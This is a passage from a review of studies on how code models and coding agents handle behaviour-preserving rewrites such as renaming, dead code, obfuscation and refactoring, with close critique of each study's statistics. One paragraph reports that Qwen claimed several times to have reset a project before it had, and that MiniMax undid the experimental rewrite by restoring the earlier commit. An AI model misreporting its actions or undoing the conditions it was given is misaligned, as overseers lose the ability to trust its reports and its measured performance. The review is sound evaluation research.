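Swapped built-ins and operators are extreme cases, so everyday superficial changes are a fairer test of the claim about size. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, using versions of DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters. They exchanged `for` and `while` loops, reversed the branches of `if` statements, renamed variables and reordered parameters.

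They defined robustness as the average similarity between a model's output for the original program and its output for the variant:

- robustness = average of sim(output for original, output for variant)

For output prediction, the similarity is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 if they differ. For summaries, a separate model turns each one into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is close to 1 when the summaries have similar meanings.

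On output prediction, robustness stayed between 0.64 and 0.69 across the three model sizes, so about a third of the answers changed after an edit that should have made no difference. On summaries, robustness was about 0.92 at every size. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the task affects robustness far more than the number of parameters does.

This definition ignores whether an answer is right, so a model that gives the same wrong answer twice counts as fully robust. Correct answers to equivalent programs always agree, so agreement should rise as larger models get more answers right. But Nguyen and colleagues tested each model on programs it had written itself to solve 164 programming problems, so the three sizes faced different programs. If the largest model wrote more complicated code, its test was harder. The programming language mattered more than size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model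 scored 0.69 on Java and 0.53 on Python, so the range of 0.64 to 0.69 is probably for Java.

DeepSeek-Coder's high score on summaries is less impressive than it looks, because its summaries also barely changed when Nguyen and colleagues made edits that did change a program's behaviour, such as reversing a condition. The average difference was only about 0.09. In one example, they reversed both conditions in `isPrime`, so that it returned `false` for every number from 2 upwards. Code Llama, another of the models they tested, still described it as a check for prime numbers. A model can therefore score well on robustness by largely ignoring the details of the code, and a larger model that did so would not raise its score by reading more carefully.

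### Models trained to repair bugs

Rabbi and Yang tested models that other researchers had already trained to fix Java bugs. They used two versions of a model called PLBART and three of CodeT5, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Of their eight kinds of change, renaming a single local variable did the most damage. The new name came from a language model and looked natural. On the 100 bugs to which this change applied, success fell by between 50.5% and 57.3% in relative terms:

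| Model | Published success rate | Relative drop | Bugs fixed, as implied by the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLBART base | 14.5% → 6.5% | 55.0% | 17 → 7 |
| PLBART large | 21.9% → 9.9% | 54.7% | 28 → 11 |
| CodeT5 small | 19.4% → 8.3% | 57.3% | 24 → 9 |
| CodeT5 base | 24.8% → 12.3% | 50.5% | 33 → 14 |
| CodeT5 large | 23.7% → 11.5% | 51.4% | 31 → 13 |

The table includes the last column because the published rates appear to contain a small arithmetic error. A model tested on 100 bugs cannot have a success rate of 24.81%, but 33/133 is 24.81%. The other rates in the table fit the same pattern, as if the researchers had added the number of fixed bugs to the total before dividing. If so, the real relative drops are slightly larger, at 58% to 63%, and the drops for the base and large versions differ by only about one bug.

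Rabbi and Yang's results suggest that size makes no consistent difference among the models they tested. Seven of the eight changes applied to enough programs to be informative, which gives 14 comparisons between a large version and a base version. The large version has the bigger relative drop in 5 of them by the published rates, and in 6 by the implied counts. These results don't support the "often" in their statement that larger models "often degrade more than their smaller counterparts".

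The result for renaming local variables is also odd. When Rabbi and Yang renamed a parameter by the same method, success changed by less than 6% in relative terms, and two of the five models improved slightly. They suggest that the two kinds of renaming may interact differently with the repair patterns the models have learned, but they don't test this. It is hard to see why a model would depend so heavily on the names of local variables and hardly at all on those of parameters, so the 50% figure needs replication before anyone applies it to other models.

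### Ninety-six models rewriting their own code

*EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison of sizes, covering 96 models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. A model receives a description of a short Python task and writes a program. If the program passes its tests, the model summarises it, and the summary becomes the description for the next round. The loop ends when a program fails or after ten rounds.

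This measures self-consistency over repeated rewriting, which is related to sensitivity but distinct from it. The model makes all the changes itself, and its own summary can lose a requirement. In one example, o3-mini wrote a correct check for whether a list was a full run of consecutive numbers without duplicates. By the fifth round, its description no longer excluded duplicates clearly enough, and the new program accepted them.

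The score gives extra credit for lasting longer:

- score = sum over i of ( nᵢ × i² × sᵢ ) / ( M × T )

nᵢ is the number of tasks that lasted exactly i rounds, M is the maximum number of rounds (ten), and T is the total number of tasks. The factor sᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the description's meaning drifted just before the failure. A task that lasts all ten rounds contributes 10 to the average, while one that lasts five contributes at most 2.5.

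Fang and colleagues conclude that post-training, the instruction and reinforcement training that follows a model's initial training on text, matters more than size. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 28th with a score of 6.79, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 32B ranked 13th with 7.25. They also cite the high rank of o3-mini as a success for small models, but OpenAI has not published its size. The clearest support for their conclusion comes from two models they don't discuss together. The original Qwen3-235B scored 3.93, and a later version of the same size with different post-training scored 7.69. However, Fang and colleagues limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have cut off models that reason at length before answering.

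Within single families, however, their scores show a different pattern:

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 3.42, 5.32, 5.95, 6.34, 6.68, 7.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | 2.64, 6.02, 6.79 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 5.77, 6.84, 6.91 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3, 6.7, 33 | 1.34, 1.11, 5.77 |

Fang and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the score rose with each increase in size. Llama and Gemma also improved with size. Qwen 32B beat the much larger Llama 405B, but the two come from different developers, so this result is compatible with size helping within each family. Nguyen and colleagues found no effect of size in DeepSeek-Coder, yet in Fang and colleagues' tests its largest version scored about five times as high as the two smaller ones.

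Part of this rise comes from larger models solving more tasks in the first round, since a model that fails many of them gets a low score however consistent it is. The ranking by this score is mostly a ranking of coding ability. Fang and colleagues stress that 88 of the 96 models change rank when sorted by it instead of by first-round accuracy, but most of the shifts are small, and only about one pair of models in ten reverses order. So neither the rise within families nor the gap between developers measures robustness alone.

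### Separating size from data and training

Developers usually train larger models on more text. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use "model size" to cover both parameters and training data, and McKenzie and colleagues use "larger" to mean trained with more computation. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the extra parameters or the extra data strengthened the models' expectations. The CodeGen models with additional Python training did worse, which suggests that more data alone can strengthen those expectations. A proper test would be to train models of several sizes on the same data, give them the same post-training, and evaluate them all on the same superficial changes.

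Post-training further complicates the comparison because it can raise or lower sensitivity. The InstructGPT models did worse than the basic GPT-3 models on the built-in swap, despite their extra training in following instructions. When McKenzie and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake, inverse scaling was stronger in two series that had also received such training. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, attribute greater stability to newer post-training. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since developers have changed what they train for. But because of post-training, a difference between two released models is rarely good evidence about the effect of size alone.

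Another weakness is the small number of sizes. With three sizes, a correlation must exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with four it must exceed 0.95. Only families with more sizes can show a convincing trend. Many of the models that show no benefit from size are also old or small. The repair models have under a billion parameters, OPT and GPT-3 predate modern post-training, and the DeepSeek-Coder models came out before reasoning training became common.

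*CodeCrash* tested the same changes on 17 models and found that larger models in most families lost a smaller share of their accuracy. This result and the rising scores in *EVALOOOP* make it hard to defend the claim that size never helps. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that size doesn't guarantee lower sensitivity. A model can become much better at ordinary programs while staying almost as likely to misread an unusual one, as the Qwen2.5 results with swapped operators show. All of these tests used short, isolated tasks or programs that a model could not run. Mahmud and colleagues tested agents that could run the code in real projects, and in one setting the stronger agent lost more than the weaker one.

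## The case that a small sensitivity persists in the strongest models

An agent working in a real project can recover from a misreading by reopening a file, running the tests and trying another fix, so a rewrite that changes a model's answer about one function may not stop it from fixing the bug. But agents find relevant code by searching for words and judge their fixes by reading test results, and rewritten code can mislead them in both steps. The argument for a persistent sensitivity is that agents don't fully recover. The performance of frontier agents no longer drops sharply on rewritten code, but they solve slightly fewer tasks and do more work on the ones they solve.

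### Four models, two harnesses and 54 tasks

The main evidence comes from Mahmud and colleagues, who ran four models in two harnesses on two sets of tasks, for a total of 16 configurations. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B. Opus 4.5 dates from 2025, and stronger models have been released since. One harness, mini-SWE agent, gives the model only a command line and keeps the whole run in a single history. The other, OpenCode, has 13 tools for searching, editing and browsing, and can delegate parts of the job to subagents.

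The tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, were all ones that Opus 4.5 had solved before. This selection leaves Opus's score more room to fall than the other models' scores, because a model that fails a task on the original code cannot do worse on the variants.

To make a variant, their program picked three of the 14 kinds of change at random and rewrote 70% of the eligible places in each file it selected. Nine of the kinds rewrite existing code, for instance by swapping the branches of an `if`, reversing a comparison, adding a double negation or splitting a string in two. The other five insert code that has no effect, such as an always-true condition around a block or a decoy containing a word from the issue. Here is the `while` version of `count_above` after loop unrolling, which copies out one round of the loop:

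```python
def count_above(numbers, limit):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(numbers):
        if numbers[i] > limit:
            total = total + 1
        i = i + 1
        while i < len(numbers):
            if numbers[i] > limit:
                total = total + 1
            i = i + 1
        break
    return total
```

The result is the same as before, but a reader now has to work out that the outer loop runs at most once.

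Renaming is much milder in these tests. To avoid breaking anything in a large project, the renaming tool skips function names, parameters, loop variables and every variable that a function assigns more than once. It would change nothing in `count_above`, since `numbers` and `limit` are parameters, `i` is a loop variable and the function assigns `total` twice. The experiment therefore gives a good deal of evidence about how models handle contorted and padded code, but little about how they handle unfamiliar names.

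With 20 runs on each original task and one on each of its 20 variants, the experiment took 17,280 runs in all. Running each variant several times might seem safer, but Mahmud and colleagues show that for a fixed number of runs it would make the estimate worse:

- variance of the estimated success rate = (K × σ² + ν) / R

For a fixed total number of runs, running each variant once gives the most precise estimate of the average success rate, because it covers the most variants. Suppose the chance of success has a variance of 0.04 between variants, and runs on the same variant have an average variance of 0.12. Then 20 variants run once each give a typical error of about 9 percentage points, while four variants run five times each give about 13. But one run per variant can't identify the harmful variants or give a strict robustness score.

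### The size of the loss

Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, by at most 6.7 points, and rose by less than one point in the other three. The table averages the four models in each harness, and its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Harness and task set | Success on originals | Drop in points | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent, Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 | 1.5% | 1.12 |
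| OpenCode, Verified | 81.2% | 1.9 | 2.3% | 1.10 |
| mini-SWE agent, Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 | 2.5% | 1.08 |
| OpenCode, Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 | 4.6% | 1.18 |

Across all 16 configurations, the success rate falls by an average of about 2.2 points from about 81%, a relative drop of less than 3%. The 2024 models compared in *CodeCrash* lost 14% or more. The gap does not measure progress, because *CodeCrash* rewrote whole programs that the models could not run, while the agents worked in projects where most lines were unchanged.

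Such small losses could be noise. The 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero in six configurations, but no pairing of model and harness had such an interval on both task sets. The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because Mahmud and colleagues computed them by simulating new results for each task at its observed success rate. This method treats a task that an agent solved 20 times out of 20 as one it could never fail.

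The direction of the results is better evidence than any single interval. If rewriting made no difference, each configuration would be about as likely to improve as to get worse, and 13 or more of the 16 would get worse only about 1% of the time. Across the 432 combinations of task, model and harness, success also fell in 144, rose in 79 and stayed the same in the rest. It is fairly safe to conclude that these rewrites do some harm on average, but the size of the harm to any particular agent is much less certain.

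### A few tasks carry most of the loss

The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks account for 4.8 of those points. Success fell by 50 points on a task from the chat program Element, and by 40 and 35 points on two tasks from the library catalogue Open Library. Success on the other 23 tasks fell by about 2.1 points on average, close to the figure for all configurations.

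A single task can also hide a loss in a model's average. On one task from the plotting library seaborn, MiniMax in OpenCode did 55 points better on the variants than on the original. Its average drop on SWE-bench Verified was 0.5 points, but would have been about 2.6 without that task. Some of these swings must be chance. With 20 runs on each side, Mahmud and colleagues could distinguish only changes of roughly 25 points or more from zero, and only 14 of the 432 pairings passed that test.

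Mahmud and colleagues claim that a ranking of models by robustness does not carry over from one harness or task set to another. In mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points, the least of the four models. In OpenCode on the same tasks, it lost 5.5, the most. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus lost more than any other model in mini-SWE agent and less than any other in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues call this a jagged frontier and conclude that robustness depends on the model, the harness and the tasks together.

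The general point is sound, but the evidence is stronger for some reversals than for others. MiniMax appears to do better in OpenCode, where it drops 0.5 points, than in mini-SWE agent, where it drops 2.7, but the seaborn task explains most of that difference. Qwen's reversal is harder to dismiss because its worst task in OpenCode, which lost 40 points, adds only about 1.4 points to its average drop there.

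Mahmud and colleagues also find that the simpler harness is more robust, by about 1.8 points on SWE-bench Pro but only half a point on Verified. Opus shows the opposite on Pro. Their results are consistent with extra tools and secondary agents creating more places where odd code can interfere, but two harnesses are too few to establish this.

### Extra work on tasks that agents still solve

Success rates alone miss some of the effect. Mahmud and colleagues also compared how many tokens the model read and wrote in successful runs. On SWE-bench Verified, token use rose in all eight configurations, by between 4.0% (Opus in mini-SWE agent) and 22.9% (MiniMax in OpenCode), and every interval excluded zero. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly changed in mini-SWE agent. Long failed runs cannot explain the increase because the comparison leaves them out.

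The agents' costs rose mostly because each step cost more, while the number of steps grew little. On Verified, it never rose by more than 9.9%. In 13 of the 16 configurations, the model read more text per step. Part of this increase would occur without any confusion, because inserted conditions and dead methods make files longer and so more expensive to read. The cost increases are therefore an upper limit on the extra cost that confusion causes.

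In mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified, Opus, by contrast, took fewer steps on the variants of every task, 19.8% fewer on average, but wrote about twice as much in each step. This uniformity is puzzling because the variants ranged from a few local edits to changes throughout the repository, and confusion caused by particular rewrites would normally vary from task to task. On SWE-bench Pro, the reduction in steps was only 1.3%. Some other difference between the two sets of runs may be responsible for the shift.

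### How rewritten code gets in the way

To see what went wrong, Mahmud and colleagues read 20 complete runs by hand. They picked most of them because the results were unusual or because a language model had flagged the rewrite as a likely cause. The runs therefore show how failures can happen but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

Decoy variables can mislead a model's search. On an Open Library task, Opus searched the project for a word from the issue and found several unused variables that contained it. A programmer's search would return them too, but the programmer could often tell from the surrounding code that nothing used them. This is a failure to find the right place in the code, and a model could make it even if it perfectly understood every function it opened.

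Agents also spend effort cleaning up the changed code. On a task from the web browser qutebrowser, Opus worked out the values of the always-true conditions and simplified them as part of its fix. The simplification was unnecessary, and each extra edit could break something. On the same project, MiniMax avoided the rewritten files and looked for the information elsewhere, which made its search longer.

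Kimi made a more serious mistake on a task from the testing tool pytest. One of the project's tests failed after its edit. The edit was at fault, but Kimi blamed a string in the code under test that the rewrite had harmlessly split in two, and it submitted an incorrect fix.

Some agents noticed the rewrite and removed it. In one run, MiniMax saw in the project's history that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version before finishing its work. Qwen also decided to reset a project, and reported several times that it had done so before it actually did. When an agent restores the original code, the experiment no longer tests that agent on a variant, so the measured loss may be too small. Agents could rarely do this in an ordinary project, where awkward code accumulates over years and can't be removed by undoing a single commit.

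Agents also detected the changes inconsistently. On a task from the Requests library, Opus repeatedly opened rewritten files and never mentioned anything odd, although agents had noticed the same kind of change elsewhere.

### New names throughout a project

Since the renaming tool left most names alone, the small average loss may partly reflect how little the names changed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested the opposite case. They gave the agent a translated view of the project in which its own files, classes and functions all had new, plausible names. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. A translator converted the agent's commands back before running them, so the underlying project stayed the same. They also tried rewording the issue, reordering the functions within files and rewriting the code near the correct fix. All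 the agents ran in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Originals | Code near the fix rewritten | New names | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Rewriting the code near the fix lowered scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points, in line with the losses that Mahmud and colleagues measured. Changing names lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points with all the changes combined, on 300 tasks that Chen and colleagues selected because models showed the clearest signs of remembering them.

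The extra work was also far greater. With all four changes, DeepSeek took more than twice as many actions. Chen and colleagues classified the actions of two models, and for each, over 80% of the additional actions were spent exploring the project. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same fix both times. An agent that knows Django can go almost directly to the right file, but it loses that advantage when `django/db/models` has another name.

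These losses may therefore come from familiarity with famous projects. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes, though it read 22% more text with the changes. The equal scores fit that explanation, but if the model had lost the same share of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

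The effect of renaming also depends on the model, the task, and whether the new names are uninformative or misleading. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) asked four generative models from 2024 or earlier which of two descriptions fitted a program. With neutral placeholders for names, GPT-3.5 fell from 92.8% to 81.4%, while Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o-mini stayed within half a point of their original scores of about 99%. With names taken from the program that the wrong description matched, GPT-3.5 fell to 52.4%, close to chance, and the other three, which placeholders had barely affected, fell to between 73% and 79%. On a code-completion task, GPT-3.5 was no longer the most affected by misleading names, which reduced the number of problems solved by about 17% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini and by about a third for Llama and DeepSeek. Neutral placeholders raised DeepSeek's score on that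 task from 86.2% to 89.4%.

### Whether losses this small matter

Even if all of these measurements are correct, they may matter little in practice, and the best evidence for this comes from Mahmud and colleagues' own results. In three of the four combinations of harness and task set, the four models ranked in the same order by success rate on the variants as on the originals. In the fourth, two models that had been 0.2 points apart swapped places. Someone choosing an agent by its success rate would have made the same choice with or without the rewrites. The harness also matters more than the rewrites. On SWE-bench Verified, the same four models' success rate on the original tasks was about 8 points higher in mini-SWE agent than in OpenCode.

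The rewrites are also odder than most real code. Few projects contain so many double negations, split strings and methods that never run, so an agent that loses two points on them might lose less on a colleague's ordinary style. Mahmud and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, because they chose the changes at random and a search for harmful ones would do more damage. That is right for code disguised on purpose, but the results are not necessarily a lower bound for ordinary variation in style.

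However, an average over 54 tasks is a poor guide for a team that works on one project. Most tasks barely changed, while a few became much harder, and nobody can yet predict which ones will. Results on tasks from qutebrowser and the automation tool Ansible got worse in seven of the eight pairings of model and harness, so the harm may be concentrated in certain projects. Even the average drop, 2.2 points from 81%, means about 12% more failures, each of which someone has to find and repair. A fix that passes the tests but also tidies unrelated code takes longer to review, and neither the success rate nor the token cost includes that work.

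The loss is close to negligible for choosing between agents, at least for local rewrites like these. It matters more as evidence about how models work, because an agent that relied only on what the code does should not lose tasks when the code's behaviour stays the same. But some of the loss comes from searching, where words are the only clue available, so that part is not evidence that the models misunderstood the programs.

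The small figures also apply only to small edits. All 14 kinds of change stay within a single function or class, but programmers often move code between functions and files, and agents' performance has dropped far more under that kind of refactoring.

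## The case that sensitivity moves to combined changes and ordinary refactoring

Most sensitivity tests use the same few textbook rewrites, and strong models may have learned to handle those without becoming less sensitive in general. Combining several edits can remove the clues that a model would use to undo any one of them. Programmers also rarely add junk code, but they do refactor, which means reorganising code to make it easier to maintain without changing what it does. Refactoring often spreads one piece of logic over several functions or files. If strong models have learned only the textbook rewrites, their sensitivity has mostly moved to changes that researchers seldom test, rather than faded.

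### Sixteen security puzzles in 24 versions

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in capture-the-flag security puzzles. Each is a program with a deliberate weakness, which the player has to understand well enough to recover a secret string, the flag. The researchers chose 16 Python puzzles that strong models could already solve reliably, so that any drop in performance would be visible. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, generated 23 other versions of each puzzle and checked that the known solution still worked.

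Some versions replace every name in the puzzle with a random one. Others insert one kind of useless code: loops that never start, conditions that never hold, functions that do nothing for the program, or irrelevant comments. A combined version inserts all four. Each of these exists with and without renaming. Half of the 24 versions also go through PyObfuscator, which encrypts text and compresses the program so that it must be unpacked before it can be read.

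The agents ran on nine models released between June and December 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Four of the models also ran with a high reasoning setting, for a total of 13 configurations, but the setting made little difference. With five runs per version, each kind of change got 1,040 attempts. An agent could run commands and scripts, guess the flag up to three times, and use up to 200,000 tokens.

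| Change to the puzzle | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Comments inserted | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Conditions inserted | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| Functions inserted | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Loops inserted | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| All four inserted | 64.0% | 55.7% |
| PyObfuscator alone | 28.4% | 27.1% |

Renaming alone, which changed so many of code2vec's answers in 2020, lowers these agents' scores by 0.7 points. Most of the single insertions lower them only a little more. Inserted loops lower them the most, probably because Evolve-CTF gives the loops complicated conditions and an agent has to work out that they never run.

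The agents' success rate falls sharply only when all four insertions are combined. The average slightly understates this drop, because three of the 16 puzzles only require running a supplied script, and nearly every model solved those in every version. If those three are counted as solved in every version, the agents solved about 56% of the other 13 puzzles in the combined version, compared with about 97% in the original.

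### Four insertions and the sum of their parts

Four small losses can add up to a large one without any special effect of combining them. If each insertion acted independently, the share of successes that survived all four would be the product of the shares that survived each one:

- 98.0% × (97.0/98.0) × (95.1/98.0) × (94.3/98.0) × (88.5/98.0) ≈ 82%

The agents scored 64.0%, which is 18 points lower. The gap would probably be larger if Evolve-CTF did not limit the combined version to about as much inserted code as a single insertion adds. That limit leaves only about a quarter of the usual amount of each kind.

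Most of these attempts failed because they ran out of tokens. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failed attempts hit the token limit, and only 1.1% ended with three wrong flags. The 97.9% figure mainly describes the versions obfuscated with PyObfuscator, which account for most of the failures. But even if every other kind of failure had occurred on the readable versions, the token limit would still account for at least 85% of the failures there.

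A fixed token limit can turn a steady rise in effort into a sudden fall in success. Suppose a puzzle normally takes 60,000 tokens, each insertion adds 40,000, and the limit is 200,000. The agent needs only 100,000 tokens with any single insertion, but with all four it needs 220,000 and fails.

The tool calls that Honarvar and colleagues counted fit this account. Averaged over the 13 configurations, an agent made about 4.5 calls on an original puzzle. Comments added 0.3 calls, conditions 0.9, functions 1.1 and loops 2.2. If these increases added up, the combined version would take 9.0 calls. It took 9.2, and would have taken more if the limit had not cut many runs short. The increases in calls were therefore roughly additive, unlike the losses of success.

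It is still surprising that a mixture with a quarter as much of each kind of clutter took as much effort as four full doses. One explanation is that an agent can learn to skip a single repeated kind of clutter, whereas a mixture, with functions inside loops inside conditions, has no single pattern to filter out. The agents did search more, using the search command `grep` 1,786 times on the combined versions and at most 26 times on the originals.

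Renaming also did more harm in cluttered code, causing a drop of 8.3 points when added to the combined insertions, compared with 0.7 on its own. The puzzle's original names probably help an agent tell the real code from the padding, and random names remove that clue.

Combining edits affects strong models much less when the program is short and they can see all of it. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) applied one to five textbook edits to short Python programs and asked models whether the result was equivalent to the original. In half of the pairs, one of the edits changed the program's behaviour. Qwen3-235B answered correctly for 99.9% of pairs after either one edit or five, but only when it wrote out its steps. From one edit to five, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, from 98.9% to 91.9% for Mistral-Small-24B, and from 78.6% to 60.7% for Llama 3.1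 8B.

A yes-or-no question can hide some of a model's confusion, however. When Saghatchian and colleagues asked which edit had changed the code's behaviour, Mistral-Small-24B was right 94% of the time after one edit and about 35% after five. GPT-OSS-120B was still right 98% of the time after five. These models also saw both versions side by side, unlike an agent working on rewritten code.

Combining changes does no extra harm in full software projects either. Chen and colleagues tested four changes to SWE-bench projects separately and together. With all four changes, the same multiplication predicts that GPT-5.1 would solve 34.9% of the tasks, GPT-5.4-mini 35.7% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash 61.8%. They actually solved 36.2%, 35.6% and 66.8%. Mahmud and colleagues mixed three kinds of edit in every variant and still measured a loss of only about two points. The strong effect in Evolve-CTF therefore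 seems to require both edits to the lines an agent must read and a limit on its effort that is tight enough to matter.

### Refactorings copied from real commits

A commit is one recorded change to a project, and neighbouring commits often contain the same undiscovered flaw in slightly different code. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) took project versions in which an agent had found a known security flaw and had the agent look for the same flaw in the commits just before and after. The agent kept switching between finding the flaw and missing it. In the networking library Mongoose, it found the flaw in one commit but missed it in the neighbouring one, where the only difference was that a short step was in a separate function in another file.

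Flips like this are weak evidence by themselves. If an agent succeeds 63% of the time, two runs on identical code will give different results up to 46% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues therefore built a controlled test. They collected 2,047 C and C++ commits and used a language model to describe the recurring kinds of edit, leaving out those that only changed names. After grouping the descriptions, they kept the 21 most common kinds of refactoring. Eleven change the code's structure, for example by moving repeated statements into a shared function. Six guard against errors, for example by checking the value that a call returns, and four are meant to speed up the code, for example by moving work out of a loop. An agent applied one kind at a time to whole projects. The researchers then rebuilt each project, ran its tests and confirmed that the known flaw was still there.

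The tasks came from CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent under test received the code without any description of the flaw, and had to demonstrate the flaw to succeed. Each run could cost up to $2 or take up to 100 steps. The last two columns average over the 21 kinds of refactoring:

| Model and harness | Originals | After one refactoring | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
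| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63.3% | 36.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53.3% | 32.2% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.7% | 17.6% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 26.7% | 17.6% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 16.7% | 11.7% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.2% | 38.0% |
| Average | 32.8% | 20.4% | |

Every pairing lost between 30% and 42% of its successes, far more than the agents that Mahmud and colleagues tested on SWE-bench did. GPT-6 Sol lost almost the same share as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are the newest models anyone has tested this way. Zhu and colleagues left out Claude Mythos because few people could use it, and stronger models have come out since.

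They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol six textbook rewrites of the same projects. Its average success on those was 49.7%, against 36.8% for the refactorings. The averages conceal a wide spread, as a selection of the results shows:

| Change | Type | Success of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reformat the code | textbook | 66.7% |
| Turn `if` chains into `switch` | textbook | 65.0% |
| None | | 63.3% |
| Remove comments | textbook | 58.3% |
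| Turn classes into plain data structures | refactoring | 55.6% |
| Insert dead code | textbook | 53.3% |
| Remove dead code | refactoring | 43.3% |
| Move repeated code into a shared function | refactoring | 33.3% |
| Turn loops into recursion | textbook | 31.6% |
| Tie each pointer to an object that frees its memory | refactoring | 25.0% |
| Rename identifiers | textbook | 23.3% |

Success on the four mild textbook rewrites averages about 61%, within three points of the originals, which supports the claim that most standard rewrites have little effect on a strong model. All 21 refactorings lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success, and even the least harmful, turning classes into plain data structures, lowered it by 8 points. But the worst result of all came from renaming, the most familiar textbook rewrite.

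Combining refactorings lowered success further. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 33.3% with repeated code moved into a shared function, 36.7% with returned values checked, and 33.3% with work moved out of loops. It was 23.3% to 30.0% with pairs of these refactorings and 20.0% with all three. Zhu and colleagues describe this as compounding, and every combination did lower success more than any of its parts. But the combinations did less harm than independent effects would have, which would have left success at 18% to 19% for the pairs and 10% for all three. This is the reverse of the result in Evolve-CTF. The likely reason is that the three refactorings make the agent fail many of the same tasks, so combining them adds fewer new failures.

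Claude Opus 5 shows the opposite pattern on the one pair of changes it was tested on. By itself, adding locks around shared data raised its success rate from 26.7% to 30.0%, while turning functions into templates lowered it from the same baseline to 23.3%. If the two effects were independent, its success rate with both changes would be about 26%, but it was 16.7%, a difference of about three runs.

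### How much weight the refactoring results can bear

Zhu and colleagues describe a pool of 186 tasks, one for each project, but their success rates suggest they tested far fewer. For the originals and 16 of the 21 refactorings, every rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth, as ten tasks run three times would give. The rates for the other five refactorings fit six, eight or nine tasks. The costs are also consistent with a smaller test. At $2 a run, running all 186 tasks three times on the originals and each of the 21 refactorings would cost about $24,600 per model, close to the $24,000 they considered too expensive. Ten tasks would cost at most about $8,000 for all six pairings, and they report spending roughly $10,000 on their subset. Ten is still an inference, because they measured the size of the edits on 17 or 18 codebases. The textbook rates fit 60 runs each, perhaps the same ten tasks run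 six times.

With ten tasks, one task that goes from always solved to never solved moves the score by 10 points. Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs up to nine times and found that the gap between originals and variants stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points for the most damaging refactorings. Random variation between runs is therefore not the cause, but more runs on the same tasks can't show whether the gap would be similar on different ones. The ranking of refactorings is even less certain, because the three with the largest average relative drops have results for only eight or nine tasks but are compared with the originals of all ten. If the missing tasks were easy, those drops are too large.

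The way they chose the tasks may also exaggerate the loss. They kept only those that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code, with more reasoning than in the main test. If success depends on which equivalent version of a project an agent sees, this rule favours tasks whose original version happened to suit GPT-5.6 Sol, and almost any other version will then look worse. An experiment on four tasks, with 12 runs per condition, is consistent with this. GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell from 50.0% on the original code to 41.7% when repeated code was moved into shared functions, and to 8.3% when shared functions were copied back into the places that used them. Removing dead code and inserting it also each lowered success. When a change and its opposite both hurt, the original must have been unusually favourable, either because of the selection or because the models knew these public projects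 from training. The other five pairings had no part in the selection and still lost about a third of their successes, although the selection may have affected them too, since tasks that are easy for one model are often easy for another.

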